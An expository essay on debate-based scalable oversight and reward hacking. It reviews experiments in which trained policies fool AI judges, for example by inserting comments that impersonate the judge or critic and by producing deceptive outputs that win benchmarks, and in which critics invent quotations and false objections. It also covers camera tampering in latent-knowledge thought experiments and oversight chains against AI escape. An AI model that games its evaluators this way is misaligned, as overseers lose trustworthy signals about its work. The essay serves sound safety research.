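The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A judge trained to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen pixels was right 59.4% of the time. Two agents then saw the whole image, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The honest agent won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could pick the most promising of the nine wrong digits. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest agent won 85.2% of debates. In these debates, the liar had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest agent won 74.4% of the time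 with six pixels.

A search program chose the agents' moves, so the experiment did not test training. The agents also could not lie about a pixel, so the result is good evidence that honesty has an advantage when agents cannot make up facts. It is weaker evidence about verbal arguments, where they can.

### An opponent that learns

Let $J$ be the judge's score for an answer $x$, with or without a critique $c$. Training against the judge alone and training by debate, in its simplest form of one answer and one critique, then aim at different things:

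$$\max_x J(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_x \min_c J(x, c)$$

Suppose the policy learns that the judge accepts any step introduced by "as is well known". With no critic, the phrase is always rewarded, so training reinforces it until the policy uses it throughout its answers. A larger fixed judge may reject such steps, but the policy then has the rest of the run to find another trick. A critic trained alongside the policy is rewarded whenever it gets the judge to reject such a step, so it gets more practice at exposing the trick as the policy uses it more often.

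But the critic lowers $J$ however it can, including by raising false objections that the judge believes. Debate therefore adds a second search for the judge's mistakes, and whether debate helps depends on which search does more damage.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 67% of the problems itself, which resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one, the case that Wang's experiment left out.

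One model wrote a solution as the proposer and argued against one as the critic. The judge read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favor and the critic's was $1 - r$, so six favorable votes gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The experiment used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

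Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also fell. Correlation is a better measure than the judge's accuracy because, if three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time but provides no information. The policy used crude tricks, inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic about 90% of the time by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

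With a critic, accuracy leveled off instead of falling, and the judge's correlation with the truth lasted much longer. Part of the delay may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and gave the proposer only half of each batch. Late in training, the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks. Slower learning is a less natural explanation for this change in behavior.

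Accuracy peaked at 72.63% with the judge alone, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with the true answers as reward. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

This percentage is fragile because the gap is small and only one run used the true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the percentage would have been 37% or 57%. A developer without true answers cannot tell when a run has peaked and should stop, so Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting plateau more useful than the extra two points.

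They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it more. With that extra round, training with the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The weakened judge's correlation with the truth started lower than the normal judge's but declined at a similar rate. In preliminary tests, the rebuttal had not helped the normal judge. Extra rounds can apparently make up for some of a judge's lack of ability, at least when the judge is weak.

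### When the critic exploits the judge

These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew long and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward longer texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

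Limiting the length of critiques may leave no room to explain a subtle error, and it did not make the critic honest. In some runs the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early on but rarely by the end, because its reward came only from rejections. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the proposer's solution. Unlike the 2018 design, in which nobody has to argue for a falsehood, this setup lets a critic facing a correct solution earn reward only by misleading the judge.

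Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which the critic exploited the judge much more. That team trained a 30B Qwen3 model on competition problems, using an 8B Llama model as the judge in some runs and the Qwen model itself in others. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first, then condemn it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge began rejecting correct solutions much more often. The stronger Qwen judge also rejected more of them, but the increase was slower and smaller. Yet the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose throughout, and with the Llama judge it rose more than it did without a critic. The results come from a single random seed.

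A judge can get worse while the policy gets better because reinforcement learning responds to differences in reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but accepts only 15% and 5% after the critic learns to pressure it into rejecting solutions. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but the policy still gains by being right. The signal is weaker because the difference has shrunk from 40 points to 10. If the critic won every time, the difference would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from. That may be what happened in the runs without word limits.

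So the two experiments are compatible. When a proposer fools the judge, wrong answers earn reward and training makes them more common. A critic that fools the judge into withholding reward from right answers does less harm, as long as some difference in reward between right and wrong answers remains. The experiments also differed in that the second team's model could already solve most of its problems. That team limited each output to 768 tokens, which is tight for a solution but several times longer than DeepMind's critiques, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning to work within the limit.

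Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable if the proposer ends up correct, because developers keep only the proposer's first answer after training and the critic exists to make that answer robust. They compare the critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who argues the case whatever the facts. Their argument is sound in principle, but it requires knowing that the proposer is still improving, which the researchers in both experiments knew from an answer key.

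### Whether the critic has to learn

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried debate with a frozen critic, which was not trained. It did about as well as the judge alone, or worse, and they concluded that training the critic together with the policy is essential.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result when it imitated debate training by selecting among outputs, which takes less compute than training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged every pair, and the group selected the solutions it rated highest and the critiques that lowered its ratings most. On the programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval without a critic made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic largely fixed this, but selecting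 the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

The disagreement matters because the case for debate over a better fixed judge depends on an opponent that adapts. One possible explanation is the amount of optimization. According to the best-of-$n$ formula, choosing the best of 20 solutions moves the policy only about 2 nats, which may be too little for it to learn to beat an ordinary critic. Training can also find a trick that works on every problem, which selection within one problem cannot do. Kenton and colleagues found signs that skill at persuading the judge transfers to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics does. Arcadia itself suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one. Nobody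 has published a full comparison of frozen and learning critics under long training, so this part of the argument remains open.

### When a judge can use a critique

A critic can help a judge only if it knows something the judge does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this without any training, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. It compares debate with "consultancy", in which the proposer argues for its own answer and no critic replies. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. In the other two, it made no difference.

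In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it had no meaningful advantage. Successful judges checked objections against the problem, whereas the others tended to summarize them. Adding a critic reduced how often one unsuccessful judge did its own checking, from 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed to only 16% to 31%. Because the successful and unsuccessful pairings differed in both the critic's advantage and the judge's handling of critiques, the experiment cannot show which matters more.

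This result weakens the assumption behind recursive reward modeling that evaluating is easier than producing. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at finding them, including the two where debate had no effect. The effect of debate depended on whether the critic could check answers better than the judge.

Where critiques helped, they mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers, the error that trains a policy to cheat. Rebuttals added nothing, but they did help over the course of training in DeepMind's test with the weakened judge.

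Even a critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones can struggle to convince a judge. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

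### People as judges

The original debate proposal had human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one of which had to defend a false statement. By design, about half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

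AI judges gave mixed results. When not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title therefore somewhat overstates the results. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger AI judges already knew most of the answers and had little to gain, and that debate may work best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind.

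People benefited more from the debate, but their accuracy afterward was still far below that of the larger AI judges before reading anything. People had also started below 50% on a two-way choice, so random guessing would have raised their accuracy.

A second experiment with people is less encouraging. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless length, jargon or a logical fallacy. The device moved verdicts toward the side using it by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Speaking order mattered more. People were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

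Liu and colleagues told the models which rhetorical devices to use and kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge. The experiment therefore measures how vulnerable people are to these devices, not how often training would produce them. But the DeepMind critic learned on its own to use bold type, capital letters and invented errors because they persuaded its judge. Irving and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty. They argued that debate needs a judge above some threshold of competence and left open whether people are above it.

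### Tasks without an answer key

Both training experiments used mathematics problems with known final answers, so the researchers could tell that accuracy had risen. Mathematics also suits critics, because an objection to a calculation is right or wrong. On a question of taste or policy, a judge has less to check an objection against and may find it harder to tell a persuasive critic from a correct one. The DeepMind task was harder than necessary in one respect, because the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. A critic could expose a faulty step without establishing whether the answer was correct, so the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

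Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to try debate next on tasks without clear answers. They suggest training smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. The result would measure only how well the policy satisfies that judge, a limitation shared by the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

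## The objection that a stronger evaluator is still a proxy

Critics of scalable oversight can accept that an evaluator with an assistant makes different, and probably fewer, mistakes than one working alone. They object that training rewards whatever the evaluator overrates, so the policy drifts toward outputs that the assisted evaluator still misjudges, and a more capable policy should find them sooner. The policy does not have to understand the evaluator's weakness to exploit it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that just keeping the outputs that score well can turn a rare error into a common one.

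Suppose, for illustration, that one in every million answers the policy writes is worthless but gets top marks. Sampling a thousand answers gives a 0.1% chance of drawing such an answer, and sampling a million gives a 63% chance. If assisting the evaluator cuts the rate to one in a billion, the chance for a million samples falls to 0.1%, but a billion samples bring it back to 63%. The stronger evaluator therefore allows a thousand times more search at the same risk. This is valuable, but it only delays the point at which further optimization makes answers worse. Reinforcement learning also searches more efficiently than blind sampling, because an answer that fools the evaluator slightly earns slightly more reward, and training builds on it.

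Several researchers hold some version of the view that a stronger evaluator is still a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that replacing human raters with AI judges "shifts the proxy gap", because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's biases. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) concludes that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized." Kenton and colleagues also accept much of the objection, even though they advocate debate. They hypothesize that strong optimization will exploit "any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training process prevents it.

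The claim about more capable policies has the least evidence. In OpenAI's experiments with reward models, a policy five times larger than another did not exploit the proxy much faster, although both were far weaker than current policies.

### When the evaluator cannot see the difference

Paul Christiano, who helped write the debate proposal, later described a case that would be difficult for any evaluator. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show. People rate the predicted footage, a model learns their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose footage the model predicts people will rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera,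 and the footage still looks perfect.

Adding cameras or asking people to watch more closely is equivalent to strengthening the evaluator. Christiano and his co-authors think this is sensible but expect it may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. If it does work, they call that "at best an empirical contingency."

They would rather ask the predictor, which must somehow represent the tampering to have predicted the doctored footage. The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations, and train it on cases where people know the right answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training: a *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, and a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. They agree in every case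 that people can check, but when the tampering is invisible, the direct translator reports it and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

This second difficulty is separate from evaluator error. Every label was correct, and training still did not settle which reporter would result. More generally, a policy could learn an unintended goal under perfectly correct rewards, if that goal calls for the same behavior as the intended one throughout training. A stronger evaluator can help by labeling harder cases where the two goals diverge, but correct rewards alone do not rule the problem out. The proxy objection does not depend on this claim, and an answer to one is not an answer to the other. (Evaluator error does make the second problem worse. A human simulator reproduces people's mistakes, so it fits flawed labels better than a direct translator does.)

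Recursive reward modeling is exposed to both. If a user trains an assistant only on questions whose answers the user can check, the assistant might become a human simulator, which tells the user what they would have concluded anyway and so doesn't help where they need it.

Christiano and colleagues reason from the worst case, where a counterexample only has to be possible. Their argument shows that this kind of training isn't guaranteed to work, but it gives little indication of how often the training would produce a human simulator. They saw no reason to think the problem couldn't be solved.

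### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when raising a proxy score can never lower the true one. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

and *unhackable* if there are none. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values all three equally. If the evaluator checks only the attic, the proxy favors a robot that cleans just the attic over one that cleans both other rooms. If the evaluator checks the bedroom as well, no such reversal remains, even though the kitchen still goes unchecked. A stronger evaluator has solved the problem completely. It could do so because the kitchen is worth no more than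 either of the rooms that the evaluator checks.

The solution fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic every other day earns an average proxy score of 0.5, while cleaning the kitchen every day earns zero but is worth twice as much to the owner. Language models have the same problem because they sample their outputs at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Restricting the set to policies with nearly the best proxy score does not help. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects.

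The proof makes no assumption about where the proxy comes from, so it also covers assisted evaluators. But the definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely. A robot that fully maximizes the two-room proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, leaving at most one room uncleaned, yet the proxy still counts as hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimized policy does worse on the true reward than some baseline, such as typical human driving. Under that test, relying on an evaluator who never looks in the kitchen may not lead to reward hacking.

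In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove from five axioms that an optimized agent puts too little effort into any quality that the evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method. They argue that the problem grows for agents that use tools, because the qualities that matter multiply with the combinations of tools, while evaluation resources grow at most in proportion to the number of tools. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and forty form 780. This is a strong argument against relying on longer checklists. It seems weaker against debate, because a critic only has to notice what is missing from the answer in front of it, if it can, rather than cover every combination in advance.

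### What average accuracy guarantees

Since perfect proxies are so rare, the practical question is how much harm an imperfect one allows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this for methods that choose among a model's answers. They measure the proxy's error over the answers $y$ that the initial policy writes:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{init}}}\left[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\right]$$

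This compares the proxy with the real worth of each answer, so it includes both reward-model error and evaluator error. On a scale from 0 to 1, even an $\varepsilon$ as small as 0.01 allows the proxy to be off by a full point on one answer in 10,000, if it is right about the rest. A search through 100,000 answers will almost certainly find at least one such answer.

The other quantity in their result is *coverage*, $C$, which describes how rare good answers are to begin with. If the initial policy writes an excellent answer one time in 100 and the ideal policy always does, $C$ is 100. Whatever method the developer uses, there are cases in which the loss compared with the ideal policy is at least

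$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, this is 0.025 when $C$ is 100 and 0.25 when $C$ is 10,000. The loss from using the same evaluator can therefore be ten times as large on a task where good answers are a hundred times rarer. Many of the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for are of this kind.

Huang, Block and colleagues give a selection method that achieves the best possible guarantee and does not get worse with more samples. It limits how strongly the selection can favor answers that the initial policy was unlikely to write. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound for ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling that grows with the reward model's largest error. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-$n$ rose and then fell, while the accuracy of Huang, Block and colleagues' method leveled off. So a low average error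 does limit the harm, as long as developers also restrict how far the policy can move. A stronger evaluator then helps in direct proportion to how much it lowers $\varepsilon$. But nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ on tasks where the true value of the answers is unknown.

The choice of restriction also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the usual penalty on KL divergence can fail when very large errors are not rare enough. Suppose errors of size $t$ or more occur in a share $1/t^2$ of the initial policy's answers. A policy that makes an error of size 1,000 once in every 1,000 answers raises its average proxy score by about 1, with a divergence of less than 0.01 nats. Making an error of size one million once in a million answers raises the score by the same amount, with a divergence of less than 0.00002 nats. The proxy score can rise without limit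 while the policy stays very close to the initial one and gets no better. If extreme errors are instead exponentially rare and unrelated to real quality, relaxing the penalty makes real quality rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models that seemed to have light tails, the safer kind, but they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice. A judge that scores from 0 to 1 cannot make enormous errors, so it avoids the catastrophe that heavy tails can cause. It can still accept every wrong answer it sees, as the weakest judges in the grade-school mathematics experiments nearly did.

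A fixed limit on the loss therefore requires more than a strong evaluator. Either the error must be small for every possible behavior, or the average error must be small and training must keep the policy close to the behavior that average covers.

### Judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that fits the objection unusually well. Their gold judge, whose scores served as the standard, was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to general user requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7B to 14B parameters, on about 164,000 scored examples. Some learned to give only a score, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained to match its scores. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4B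 to 8B parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 separate requests but took no part in training them.

All the policies trained with score-only judges ended in severe reward hacking, and most reached the maximum reward while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, much as larger reward models had for Gao and colleagues, but none prevented it. With the 4B and 8B judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

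The judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted this. Agreement here is a standard statistic on which 100 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, given rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
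| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, and the one with the lowest succeeded, at least by the gold judge's scores.

When the researchers inspected 100 outputs from the 8B Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it consistently earned its high scores by deceiving the gold judge. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the deception did not stop it. The outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored lower on the benchmark's hard prompts (39.1%), but a similar policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% there. The policies built on the other two base models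 did not match the Llama policy's benchmark results.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have made the small judge a much more faithful copy, so the policy had less reward-model error to exploit. The gold judge's own error remained, and the policy exploited it without ever training against the gold judge. An 8B policy fooled a judge fifteen times its size, so being much larger did not protect the judge. The result should lower confidence in other experiments that use a model as the gold standard, because their scores would have counted this deception as success.

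The experiment is weaker evidence against scalable oversight as its advocates propose it, because the judges were frozen, there was no critic, and nobody labeled new outputs during training. People also recognized the deception when they looked, so regular spot checks could have caught it. Oversight would be harder if people missed the deception too.

### An opponent that adapts

Kenton and colleagues are pessimistic about a *fixed* provider of reward, but their case for debate depends on a critic that learns alongside the policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues had no such critic in their training runs.

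But the judge in a debate is still fixed. Even with a perfect critic, the reward for an answer $x$ would be $\min_c J(x, c)$, its score after the most damaging critique. That is a fixed function of the answer, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues still applies. An adapting opponent therefore replaces the proxy with a stricter one. The stricter score is also more accurate if the judge can tell valid objections from invalid ones, but if invented objections work just as well, as they sometimes did in the DeepMind experiments, good answers lose along with bad ones.

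The practical benefit of adaptation is that nobody has to work out in advance how every possible answer could mislead the judge. This answers the objection well for exploits that the judge can recognize once someone points them out, but for all others it moves the problem to the judge.

Kenton and colleagues note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They hope to start with models that are not misaligned enough to collude. In their plan, people would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the procedure instead of evaluating outputs directly, which makes the audit the final evaluator.

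### Chains of overseers

The 2018 proposal left open whether errors build up along a chain of assistants. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. They had language models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and an opponent. Depending on the game, the overseer had to identify the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, spot a backdoor in a program, or stop a simulated AI from escaping. They rated the models on chess's Elo scale, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 10 games in 11. They then fitted lines for how skill in each role rises with general ability.

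They then imagined closing the gap between a trusted overseer and a much stronger system in $n$ equal steps. Each system that passes oversight becomes the overseer of the next. If $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the ratings of the overseer and the opponent at step $j$, the chain succeeds with probability

$$p = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}$$

With the best choice of $n$ and a total gap of 400 points, the success rate was 9.4% for the escape game, 10.0% for backdoors, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. The debate result is not really better than the others, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time.

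These estimates assume that skill keeps following the fitted lines, that the steps are independent, and that one failure anywhere makes the whole chain fail. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight, using models instructed but not trained to deceive. They also measured whether an overseer catches an adversary, not how far a policy can be trained against a score. More encouragingly, general ability helped the overseer in the debate and escape games but made almost no difference to the opponent, which counts against the idea that capability always favors exploitation. Under some settings of their model of the chain, splitting oversight into several steps also raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

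The objection depends largely on the assumption that a single failure is fatal. In an invented example, each step succeeds 90% of the time, so a chain of ten steps succeeds about 35% of the time. Suppose developers add a check that catches 80% of failures and never raises a false alarm, and they repeat any step it flags until the step passes. Each step then succeeds $0.90 / 0.92$, or about 98%, of the time, and the chain succeeds about 80% of the time. The 2018 induction argument depended on this kind of correction.

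Correction works only if the checks do not share the weaknesses of the systems they check. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often settle on "shared blind spots". Defenders of recursion reply that a stronger model can find more of the inputs on which its successor would fail, so developers can train the successor on a wider range of situations and may make it better aligned than its predecessor. That seems right for failures that someone recognizes on seeing them, such as a verifier accepting a single curly bracket as a solution. Finding more inputs does not help with a human simulator, because its wrong answers look right to everyone who checks them.

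Defenders also complain that critics invoke Goodhart's law without naming the measure that is supposed to diverge from the goal. The complaint is fair, because a chain of overseers is not a score that anyone maximizes. Within a training run, the measure is the judge's verdict, and the deceptive policy of Liu, Yu and colleagues shows it diverging from the goal. Between generations, the measure is whatever test developers use to decide that a model is fit to judge the next one. If they keep changing the training until a model passes, they are selecting for passing the test. Unless the models themselves learn to recognize the test and pass it, this selection is much weaker than selection within a training run, because developers may try only dozens of versions, whereas a run can score millions of outputs.
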